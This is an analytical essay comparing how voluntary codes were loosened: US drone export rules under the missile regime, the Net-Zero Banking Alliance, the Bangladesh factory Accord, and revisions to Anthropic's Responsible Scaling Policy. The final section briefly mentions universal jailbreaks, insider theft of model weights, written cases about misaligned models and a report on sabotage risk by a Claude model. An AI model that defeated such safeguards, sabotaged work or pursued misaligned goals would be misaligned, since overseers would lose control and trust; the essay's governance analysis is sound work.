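At the regime's annual meeting in October 2017, American officials circulated a paper proposing to move any air vehicle slower than 650 km/h to Category II. Speed had also been the dividing line in the missile defence talks of the 1990s. The Reaper cruises at about 370 km/h and the larger Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, at about 575 km/h, so both would have moved. Experimental jet-powered drones such as Northrop Grumman's X-47B would have stayed in Category I.

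The difficulty was to relax the rule for drones without also relaxing it for cruise missiles. According to the handbook, most cruise missiles fly at just under 900 km/h, but some cruise at half the speed of sound, or about 610 km/h at sea level. A speed limit alone could therefore relax the rule for slow cruise missiles too. The formal American proposal of March 2018 included a definition of "cruise missile" and a method for working out a drone's top speed.

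An article republished by SDQuebec reported that the other members had rejected a speed limit of 800 km/h and that the United States was expected to propose 600 km/h instead.

Christopher Ford, the US assistant secretary of state in charge of the talks, described their failure in a speech in July 2020, the day the United States announced that it would act alone. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, Ford (2020) said that many members supported the change and that the United States had repeatedly revised its proposal to meet objections, but that at least one member, which he did not name, seemed to oppose anything the United States put forward. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, had told Defense News in 2017 that Russia might block the change for reasons unrelated to drones. He had also pointed out that the United States could then apply the speed limit on its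 own.

### The 800 km/h test

On 24 July 2020, the Trump White House announced that the United States would use its "national discretion" to treat a selected group of Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. Their export would still be reviewed case by case, but without the presumption of denial. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* listed the Reaper and the Global Hawk among the drones affected. In January 2021 the Commerce Department applied the same policy to exports of civil drones, and the Biden administration kept it.

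Ford argued that the decision followed the guidelines because a presumption is not a prohibition, and even the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial can be overcome. That is true, but a court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, whereas the new policy set aside the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of aircraft. A standing exemption is also hard to reconcile with the words "rare occasions". The change is better described as a reinterpretation that loosened the rule.

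The United States kept some restraints. It promised to continue notifying other members before Category I exports, to require assurances from buyers and to monitor how they used the drones. Cruise missiles and faster drones remained under the old presumption against export.

The policy's effect on sales is hard to establish. In September 2025, five years later, the Congressional Research Service listed only France, Germany, Italy and Britain, all members of the regime, as having received Category I drones from the United States. The list covers exports, so it may leave out orders approved but not yet delivered.

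### Two more changes in 2025

On 3 January 2025, President Biden signed a memorandum that covered missiles and space rockets as well as drones. In a summary, the White House (2025) promised more flexible, case-by-case review of some Category I exports of all three to "certain partners with strong export control systems". The memorandum kept the ban on exporting complete production facilities and a general policy against helping countries outside the regime to develop or acquire Category I military missiles. It took effect immediately, but the government did not publish it, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

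The most detailed criticism came from Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official who had worked on missile controls. His *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* compared the memorandum with American policy since 1993 and found that the memorandum loosened that policy in four ways. It allowed more Category I exports to more countries, apparently including some outside the regime. It allowed more help for other members' own missile programmes, and more for foreign space rockets. It also treated space rockets more leniently than ballistic missiles, although the two are technically almost interchangeable. Western governments had relied on that similarity when they objected to the space programmes of Iran and North Korea.

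This last change affects the threshold as well as diplomacy. The 500 kg and 300 km test is based on what a rocket can do, but a rule that distinguishes a space rocket from a missile depends on what the buyer says it is for, and officials must judge whether to believe the buyer.

The State Department went further on 15 September 2025, when it announced that it would review requests to export drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that the announcement followed an April order by President Trump to reduce restrictions on foreign arms sales. The State Department had told congressional committees on 3 September that the change would open new markets and that export controls had to keep up with technology.

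| Date | Who decided | What changed | What became easier to export |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | President Trump | No presumption of denial for selected drones below 800 km/h | Large, slower drones such as the Reaper |
| January 2025 | President Biden | More flexible review of Category I exports to some partners | Some missiles, drones and space rockets |
| September 2025 | State Department | Drones reviewed like fighter aircraft | Large drones, with no speed limit announced |

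Reuters reported (via Al-Monitor, 2025) that the September decision cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's pending request for Reapers, which could become part of a $142 billion arms deal announced that May. It said the manufacturers General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril would benefit. The Washington Institute, a research organisation, observed that the US government had not yet set out clear principles on which drones it would sell to whom.

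None of the three changes needed another member's agreement. They didn't need a Senate vote either, because the Senate's 1988 condition against reinterpretation concerned treaties, and the regime isn't a treaty.

### Whether drones belong under a missile rule

Horowitz called treating drones as missiles "fundamentally incoherent" and a relic of the 1980s. Unlike a missile, a Reaper takes off from a runway, flies slowly, returns and lands. A fighter jet can carry a heavier weapon faster, yet the regime exempts it because it has a pilot. In reports published in 2014 and 2018, the RAND Corporation played down the risk that countries would use imported drones to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. If the threshold is meant to stop the spread of delivery systems for these weapons, it seems to cover many drones that few governments would choose for that purpose.

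The threshold was based on capability because intentions can change after a sale. The handbook notes that operators have converted drones to carry warheads, which in effect makes them cruise missiles for that mission. Some analysts have also warned that governments or armed groups could use drones to spread chemical or biological agents, a use that low speed may not hinder much. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the speed test's effect on proliferation was unclear.

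The stronger objection is that relaxing the rule for drones sets a precedent. In a February 2018 speech, more than two years before the first American change, Van Diepen warned that it could later justify relaxing the rule for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, because armies were increasingly using those too. In 2025 he added that other governments could claim the same "national discretion" to sell missile technology to their own friends, including adversaries of the United States.

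Supporters of further change have since made much the argument he predicted. Tom Karako, a missile specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the September decision "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient" in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. He wants the United States to supply missiles to its allies in large numbers, and in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a recorded discussion, he supported a bill in Congress to abolish the presumption of denial. He argues that missiles, like drones, are now ordinary weapons and that Russia, Iran and North Korea already trade them without regard to the regime.

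If he is right about those three, they did not need an American example. The precedent matters more for governments that still refuse sales because of the regime, such as a member whose manufacturers are losing orders. For them, an exception based on what a drone can do would be easier to limit than one based on lost sales, which any exporter can claim. The American announcements gave both reasons. In one passage of the 2020 statement, the United States complained that the standards were over thirty years old and hurt American industry. The original threshold probably did need correcting for slow, reusable aircraft, but the United States also had a commercial reason to correct it generously, and it alone decided how far to go.

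### What other governments have done

In 2020, the White House invited every member to adopt the 800 km/h test. The Congressional Research Service's September 2025 account mentions no member that did, and the guidelines still contain the original presumption. This is weak evidence that no member adopted the test, because members treat their discussions as confidential and need not publish how they apply the rule. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) also describes the September decision as unilateral.

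The United States has kept the old threshold for some purposes. In January 2026 the Commerce Department let companies export certain long-range civil drones to close allies without a licence, but not those able to carry 500 kg over 300 km, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026). In August it relaxed the rules for drones that stay in the air for less than three hours, but again kept the missile controls on Category I drones, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*.

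China announced its own revision on 19 October 2026, to take effect on 18 November. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reported that the revision tightened controls on some higher-risk items and simplified exports of others that had become common in civilian use. The Chinese commerce ministry said the controls would help the country meet its non-proliferation commitments. China was also adjusting its rules to new technology, but there is no sign that it copied the American speed test.

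Recent trade figures do not show whether the American changes won back customers. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute data in which the United States and Iran account for 86 percent of the world's military drone exports. Most of the American shipments went to Ukraine, but Reuters reported in 2025 that Washington was withholding large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia might capture the technology. Much of the American total therefore probably consists of smaller drones, which were never subject to the presumption of denial.

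## Two corporate codes: bank climate targets and factory safety in Bangladesh

The members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), like the governments in the missile export regime, followed shared guidelines and largely judged for themselves how to apply them. The NZBA began in 2021, relaxed its central climate requirement in April 2025 and closed six months later. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which clothing brands and trade unions signed in 2013, was a contract with independent inspectors and binding arbitration. Factories fell behind on repairs, but the brands could not vote to relax the rules, and unions took two brands to arbitration.

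### What the banks promised

The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI) convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA). The alliance started in April 2021 with 43 banks, according to Climate Action's *UNEP-FI announces launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance with 43 major banks*. In the alliance's commitment statement (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021), each bank promised to align the greenhouse gas emissions from its lending and investment with a path to net zero by mid-century, when removals would balance any remaining emissions. The path had to be consistent with at most 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100.

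A bank's own offices emit little, so nearly all of these emissions come from its clients. If a bank lends to a power company, it counts a share of the company's emissions as its own "financed emissions". The commitment covered what clients emit directly and through the energy they buy. It also covered emissions from their suppliers and from the use of their products, where these were significant and the data existed. An oil company's largest source of emissions is usually the fuel its customers burn.

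To set a target, a bank first chose a scenario (a modelled path for emissions) from a credible source. The scenario could overshoot its temperature limit only slightly, if at all, and could not rely heavily on technologies that remove carbon from the air. The bank then set a target for 2030 or sooner in the sectors where its clients emitted most. UNEP FI gave new members 18 months to set their first targets and required them to review their targets at least every five years.

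A target could limit total emissions or emissions per unit of output, known as emissions intensity, which can fall while the total rises. Suppose a bank finances power stations that generate 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and emit 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a total of 5 million tonnes. If it later finances 15 billion kilowatt-hours at 400 grams each, its emissions intensity has fallen by 20 percent, but the total has risen to 6 million tonnes.

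Banks had to publish their progress every year and share it with UNEP FI for review. The detailed guidelines applied on a "comply or explain" basis, so a bank could depart from them if it gave reasons. The commitment statement set no penalty for missing a target. The banks also said they expected governments to keep their own climate promises. They did not make this a formal condition, but it gave them a ready explanation if they missed their targets.

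In March 2024 the members voted to tighten the rules by making targets cover the bonds and shares that banks help clients sell. For some banks, these were the largest source of attributable emissions, according to UNEP FI (2024). Under the old rules, a bank could arrange a bond for an oil company instead of lending to it, and the emissions would not count towards its target. The change needed two-thirds of the votes cast, with more than half of the members voting, and passed comfortably, as Sustainable Investor's *NZBA sets more ambitious climate targets* reported. It was due to take effect on 1 November 2025.

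### The American banks leave

By autumn 2024, according to UNEP FI, the NZBA's 145 members in 44 countries held 41 percent of the world's banking assets. More than half of them had set 2030 targets for particular sectors based on 1.5°C scenarios.

American state officials had been investigating the largest US members for two years. In October 2022, 19 attorneys general demanded documents about the NZBA from Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *General Brnovich Joins Investigation into Six Major Banks Over ESG Investing*. A year later, Texas began reviewing several banks under a state law that bars public bodies from contracting with companies that boycott the oil and gas industries. The Texas Attorney General's Office treated NZBA membership as a sign that a bank might be boycotting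 those industries. Texas could have barred the banks from selling bonds for its public bodies.

All six banks stayed in the NZBA through these investigations, then left within about two months of Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024. JPMorgan, the last to leave, gave no reason, according to Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025). Texas then dropped its threat, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas AG After Leaving NZBA* (2025) reported. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO calculated in *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks’ climate ambitions?* that the American and Canadian departures of December and January had cut the total assets of the NZBA's members by 22 percent. Japanese and Australian banks also left.

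### The vote to relax the target

On 15 April 2025 the remaining members voted on new rules. There were 129 of them, according to *‘Net Zero banks’ turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target* (2025) by BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks. Furness (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*, that more than 80 percent of members took part and 90 percent of the votes were in favour. This means at least 72 percent of all members supported the change.

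| | Earlier guidelines | Guidance from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature goal | 1.5°C at a minimum | "Well below 2°C, striving for 1.5°C" |
| Force of the rules | Mandatory, unless a bank explained why it had departed from them | Recommended |
| Bonds and shares sold for clients | Required in targets from November 2025 | Recommended |
| Outside check on progress reports | Review by UNEP FI | Independent assurance recommended |

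The members had changed the number, the coverage and the force of the obligation in one vote. The front matter of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025) says the document creates no binding obligations for anyone. It also repeats that each bank sets its targets independently, probably because some American politicians had accused members of colluding in breach of antitrust law.

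The NZBA's chair, Shargiil Bashir of First Abu Dhabi Bank, told Reuters that the looser rules better reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy. If a bank's borrowers are not cutting their emissions, the bank can meet a 1.5°C target only by dropping many of them. That is evidence that the target was hard to reach, but not that 1.5°C was the wrong limit. The new guidance repeats that scientists consider the 1.5°C limit necessary to avoid the worst effects of climate change. On this point, the NZBA loosened its rules rather than correcting a mistake, although it announced the change openly.

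It is less clear that the American departures caused the change. BankTrack argues that they forced the NZBA to rethink its mission. But the NZBA described a year-long strategic review in its press release, which Ethical Marketing News republished as *Net-Zero Banking Alliance renews mandate with increased focus on unlocking opportunities*, so the members had begun to reconsider the rules before Trump's election. The NZBA also noted that many banks now had to report on climate under new laws, which gave them less need for a private reporting system.

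Banks kept leaving despite the concession. The Dutch bank Triodos left at once because it considered the new rules too weak, and several large European banks left over the summer. On 27 August the steering group paused the NZBA's activities and asked members whether to replace it with a published framework that had no members, according to a notice from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025). At the start of October members voted to cease operations immediately, ESG Dive (2025) reported. Press coverage did not include a tally of the vote. Banks can still use the guidance.

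### Political pressure or commercial cost

Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) linked the exits to American political pressure and the antitrust allegations. Levy and Kaplan (2025), in *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, disagree, arguing that the banks needed little pressure to leave because net-zero alliances had never made much business sense. On their account, a bank that turned away an oil company would lose the business to a rival. Their research included interviews with more than 80 executives and activists, according to the reprint of their article in Currency.

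That cost was mostly still in the future. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez, 2024) found no evidence that banks with net-zero commitments had reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted or financed more renewable energy. Their borrowers were no likelier than others to set climate targets or cut emissions, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. The banks therefore left before the NZBA had cost them much lending, possibly because the approaching 2030 deadline would eventually have required real cuts.

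*The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) found that shares in the founding banks fell by an average of 2 percent when the banks joined, which suggests that investors took the promise seriously and expected it to be costly. Later signings and exits had no significant effect on share prices. If leaving had freed a bank from a large cost, its shares should have risen, unless investors had already stopped believing in the commitment.

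Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025 and also found no meaningful average reaction to a bank's own exit, though the response to American exits tended to be more positive. Several departures pushed down the shares of the banks that remained. Hartanto et al. consider the pattern consistent with both explanations.

The timing suggests that politics triggered the departures. Commercial pressure had existed since 2021, and it is unlikely to have become decisive for six American banks in the same few weeks. But political and commercial pressure are hard to separate completely, because Texas had backed its political objection with a threat to withhold business. Levy and Kaplan's argument better explains why so few banks resisted. A bank that had gained little from membership had no strong reason to defend it, and leaving required only an announcement.

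### A contract after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed. The collapse killed at least 1,132 people and severely injured at least 2,500, according to *Extension Of The Bangladesh Accord Commitments* (Pineda, 2021).

Campaigners had already been trying to get brands to sign a binding safety agreement. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, an advocacy group, Gap helped write one but decided in October 2012 to rely on its own factory monitoring instead. After the collapse, 40 brands and retailers signed the Accord with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 the number of brands had reached 220, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. H&M, Tesco and Marks & Spencer were among the first to join, but Walmart and Gap stayed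 out (Alford 2013, *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*).

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) set up a five-year programme. A steering committee of three union and three company representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, appointed a chief safety inspector. The inspector could not also work for any company, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

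Factories that made at least 65 percent of a brand's Bangladeshi output had to undergo full inspection and make repairs. The brand's occasional suppliers first received a more limited inspection, then the full programme if that inspection showed a high risk. The inspector had two weeks to write each report and had to publish it within six weeks, together with any repair plan. Workers gained the right to refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe.

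The brand then had to require the factory to make the repairs on a timetable. If the factory did not cooperate, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020), a summary by the advocacy group Partners for Dignity and Rights, calls such economic consequences critical to enforcement. Because more than 200 brands had the same duty, a factory that refused to make repairs risked losing many of its customers.

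The brands also had to help the factories afford the repairs, either by agreeing suitable prices or other terms, or through loans, joint investment or direct payment. For the first two years they had to order at least as much as before from their main suppliers, as long as this was commercially viable and the factories met the brands' requirements. Without this rule, a brand could have avoided the expense by moving its orders to another factory.

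Each brand contributed to the programme's running costs in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million over five years. The text set no limit on what a brand might have to spend on repairs, and it had no clause allowing a brand to leave early.

### Late repairs and two arbitrations

By autumn 2014 the Accord's engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and reported more than 80,000 hazards. Repairs took much longer than inspections. In September 2019, more than a year after the original programme was due to end, factories had fixed 90 percent of the hazards found in their first inspections. But according to the Wikipedia article *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, only 254 factories had fixed all of them, while 1,120 had fixed over 90 percent. These percentages are a poor measure of the danger that remained, because a factory could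 fix nine small defects out of ten and still lack a safe way out in a fire.

The unions could hold the brands responsible for delays. A dispute went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. IndustriALL and UNI started cases against two fashion brands in July and October 2016. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the unions argued that the brands had neither made their suppliers complete repairs within the mandatory deadlines nor agreed terms that let the suppliers pay for them.

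The process was slow. Alford had criticised the drafting of the arbitration clause within days of the signing. The clause named a model law to govern the proceedings but no host city or institution to run them. The parties agreed on The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body that administers international disputes. The three arbitrators took until September 2017, 14 months after the first filing, to rule that they could hear the claims. They also ordered that the brands' names stay secret, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

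Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, one in December and the other in January. One agreed to pay $2.3 million to fix hazards, nearly as much as the maximum contribution to running costs over five years. *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre) describes the payment as among the largest a brand had made to fix dangers in its supply chain. *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (The Independent (Bangladesh), 2018) reported that the arbitrators closed the cases in July 2018, after both brands had met the settlement terms, and that the Accord would distribute the money among eligible factories.

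Because the brands settled, the arbitrators never decided whether either had broken the contract. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) describes these as the first publicly known cases under the Accord. Two cases among more than 200 brands could mean that most brands kept their promises, or that the unions could not afford to bring more. But the settlements show that a missed deadline could cost a brand money, a risk no bank faced under the NZBA's rules.

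### The handover to a local body

The Transition Accord replaced the first agreement in 2018. It corrected the arbitration clause by naming The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in advance. As with the chemical weapons deadlines, the original end date had passed before the work was complete, but the duty to finish it continued.

This time the main pressure came from inside Bangladesh. Factory owners and the government wanted the foreign-run programme to leave, and a court ordered its Dhaka office to close. A compromise in 2019 kept the office open while the parties prepared a local replacement. In June 2020 the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council took over the inspections. Factory owners, brands and unions have equal numbers of seats on its board.

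The handover kept the safety standards but changed who was in charge of applying them. Factory owners, who must carry out the repairs and often pay for them, had no seats on the Accord's steering committee but held a third of the seats on the council. This created a risk that the council would tolerate longer delays in repairs, although the owners' cooperation could also make it easier to keep inspections going.

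The brands' own promises continued under separate contracts, so their legal duty outlasted the independent inspection body that had first supported it. An International Accord, again with binding arbitration, took effect in September 2021. The parties renewed it in 2023, and they also extended the model to Pakistan.

### The brands' own safety programme

Walmart, Gap, Target and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Like the Accord, it lasted five years, inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that failed to make repairs. But unions were not parties to it, so they could not take a member to arbitration. According to the Wikipedia article, labour groups complained that it was less strict than the Accord and lacked legally binding commitments to pay for improvements.

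When the programme closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of the required repairs, a rate at least as high as the Accord's. This is weak evidence against the importance of binding arbitration, because each programme counted its own repairs and the Accord covered many more factories. Many factories also supplied brands in both programmes, so repairs made to satisfy the Accord improved the other programme's results too. The American companies may also have done more than they would have done alone because a stricter rival programme existed.

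The two programmes differed more clearly when the five years ended. The North American brands could close their programme without asking any union, while the Accord's brands signed new contracts that the unions could still enforce. During the Accord's term, a brand that wanted to relax a repair deadline would have needed the agreement of representatives of the workers at risk. The Accord got its legal force from a contract alone, whereas laws now impose some duties on AI companies regarding their safety frameworks.

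### Why the bank code was easier to abandon

The Accord kept its rules in force better than the NZBA did, probably in part because of its design. The NZBA's member banks alone decided what their rules required, could change them by a two-thirds vote and could leave at any time. A brand under the Accord had none of these options. But the two codes also differed in other ways, so comparing them is not a reliable test of design.

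One difference between the two codes is what they required of each company. Under the Accord, a brand helped to pay for sprinklers, fire doors and stronger columns, and went on selling the same clothes. To comply fully with a 1.5°C target, a bank could have had to give up profitable clients, and the burden would have grown every year until 2050.

The brands also had more power than the banks over the companies they were trying to change. A Bangladeshi garment factory depends on foreign orders and cannot easily replace several large customers at once. A big oil company that loses a loan can go to another bank, sell bonds or use its own profits, so even a bank determined to keep its promise might have achieved little alone.

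The Rana Plaza disaster also mattered because the ruins were visible and journalists could trace labels in the rubble to particular brands. A flood can't be traced to one bank's lending in the same way. Gap's refusal in 2012 suggests that brands were hard to persuade to sign a binding agreement before the collapse, but 40 signed within weeks of it. The brands that joined were also those most willing to accept arbitration, so the Accord's durability may partly reflect its membership rather than its terms.

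Finally, the banks were much more exposed to American politics. The Accord's members were mostly European, and no American state threatened them over factory repairs. The Accord faced determined political opposition in Bangladesh, and it lost control of the inspections there. A binding contract might not have saved the NZBA either. American politicians were already accusing its members of collusion, and an enforceable agreement among competing banks to restrict lending to one industry would have made that accusation easier to argue in court.

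## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023–2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, largely judges its own compliance with its safety framework, as the banks did with their climate targets. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and offered more reporting instead. In November 2026 it announced that it had met a revised threshold. The earlier version of that threshold would have required it to protect its models from theft by foreign governments.

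### Safety levels and the promise to pause

The policy originally relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last built around them. ASL-2, the baseline, included training models to refuse harmful requests, and security that would probably stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 required defences against persistent attempts at misuse, and security that would keep criminals, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing a model's weights. ASL-4 security was meant to stop state-level attackers, but Williams and Freund, in an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

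Capability thresholds determined when the company had to move up a level. Version 2.2 had two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D).

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic had to have in place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 safeguards and security |
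| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 safeguards and security (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that risks from models with misaligned goals were acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

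Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

Anthropic would treat the AI R&D-5 threshold as crossed if it observed or projected a 1,000-fold increase in "effective compute" in one year. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that the computing power behind leading models grew 4.2 times a year from 2018 to 2024. Better algorithms added a yearly factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run added a factor of 3. Together, these give growth of about 35 times a year, or roughly 1,200 times over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

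If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to pause the training of any comparable or stronger model until ASL-3 security was in place. The 2023 version had made the same basic promise to stop if models reached the next level before the safeguards were ready.

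Anthropic's board approved changes to the policy. It had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, but did not need its consent.

### Missed tests and lighter rules

Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, after a review of the policy's first year. In its version log, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, and left basic prompting techniques out of some tests. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned. It judged the risk from all four to be minimal.

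The new version relaxed some of the same rules. It doubled the maximum interval between assessments from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over good ones, and that the science was too immature to support a precise margin. These reasons are plausible, and the company published them along with its failures. But the delay had been only three days, so adding three months to the interval loosened the rule as well as correcting it.

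Under the 2023 policy, a model that could replicate and adapt by itself automatically triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The 2024 revision required only more testing and faster preparation for such a model, because Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level first set, did not justify ASL-3. But the revision also added the first threshold for AI research.

Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It would have had to work out how to recognise an ASL-4 model before it was under pressure to release one. In the changelog for version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was dropping this commitment because thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentioned the new commitment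 but not the one it had dropped.

### The competitor clause

The 2023 policy contained a narrow escape clause, which Williams and Freund quote. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world.

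The revised clause no longer required the rival to be a bad actor, the catastrophe to be imminent, or AI to be useful in preventing it. Anthropic's new justification was that if a rival was already creating the danger, its own models would add little to it. This is an argument from marginal risk, and OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Anthropic agreed that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

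The clause worked much like Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty, which let a party exceed the limits once a country outside the treaty had done so. But the naval powers had to notify and consult one another first, while Anthropic could act on its own judgement. The clause was easy to miss because it was in a footnote to a sentence about who approves policy changes. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 describes the most notable changes without mentioning the clause.

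### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before first applying it. Version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed Anthropic to controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 committed it only to controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

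The new definitions depended on access rather than skill. A "sophisticated" insider was someone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered theft by employees, but no longer by those best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. Because few employees were capable of stealing the weights, Anthropic thought they added little to this threat. This is a good reason to worry more about jailbreaks, but one employee who published stolen weights could also give many people access to an unguarded model. Anthropic announced the change and described it as a minor revision. The timing suggests that the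 burden of compliance influenced the decision, though it does not prove that the company would have failed the earlier standard.

### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It set out Anthropic's own plans alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it could not commit to following alone.

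| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | No general duty to pause |
| Security against state-level theft | Required at AI R&D-5, expected at CBRN-4 | Recommended to the industry |
| AI research thresholds | Two, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | One, close to the old AI R&D-5 |
| Doubt about whether a model has crossed the AI research threshold | Anthropic acts as though it has | Anthropic must determine that it has |
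| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |

The recommended security is roughly Security Level 4 on the RAND Corporation's scale, which corresponds to the old ASL-4 security standard. Anthropic's own plan for the AI research threshold includes ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. These measures are useful, but none requires Anthropic to be able to stop a foreign intelligence service before training its next model.

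The single AI research threshold applied once Anthropic judged that a model could produce, in one year, as much AI progress as had typically taken two years between 2018 and 2024. On 10 February, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the earlier, lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold and the requirement for a written case that came with it. It had already done some of the work for such a case by publishing, as a precaution, a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

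Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying development in two situations involving models that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must match their safeguards. Neither duty applies if even one competitor has such a model and has not contained the risk.

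Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals also strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The new arrangement resembles the 14-inch gun limit of 1936, which applied only if all the major naval powers accepted it.

### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and outside review

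Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and some that it uses only internally, assesses the overall risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge significant risks even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The old competitor clause had no check as strong as the trust's approval.

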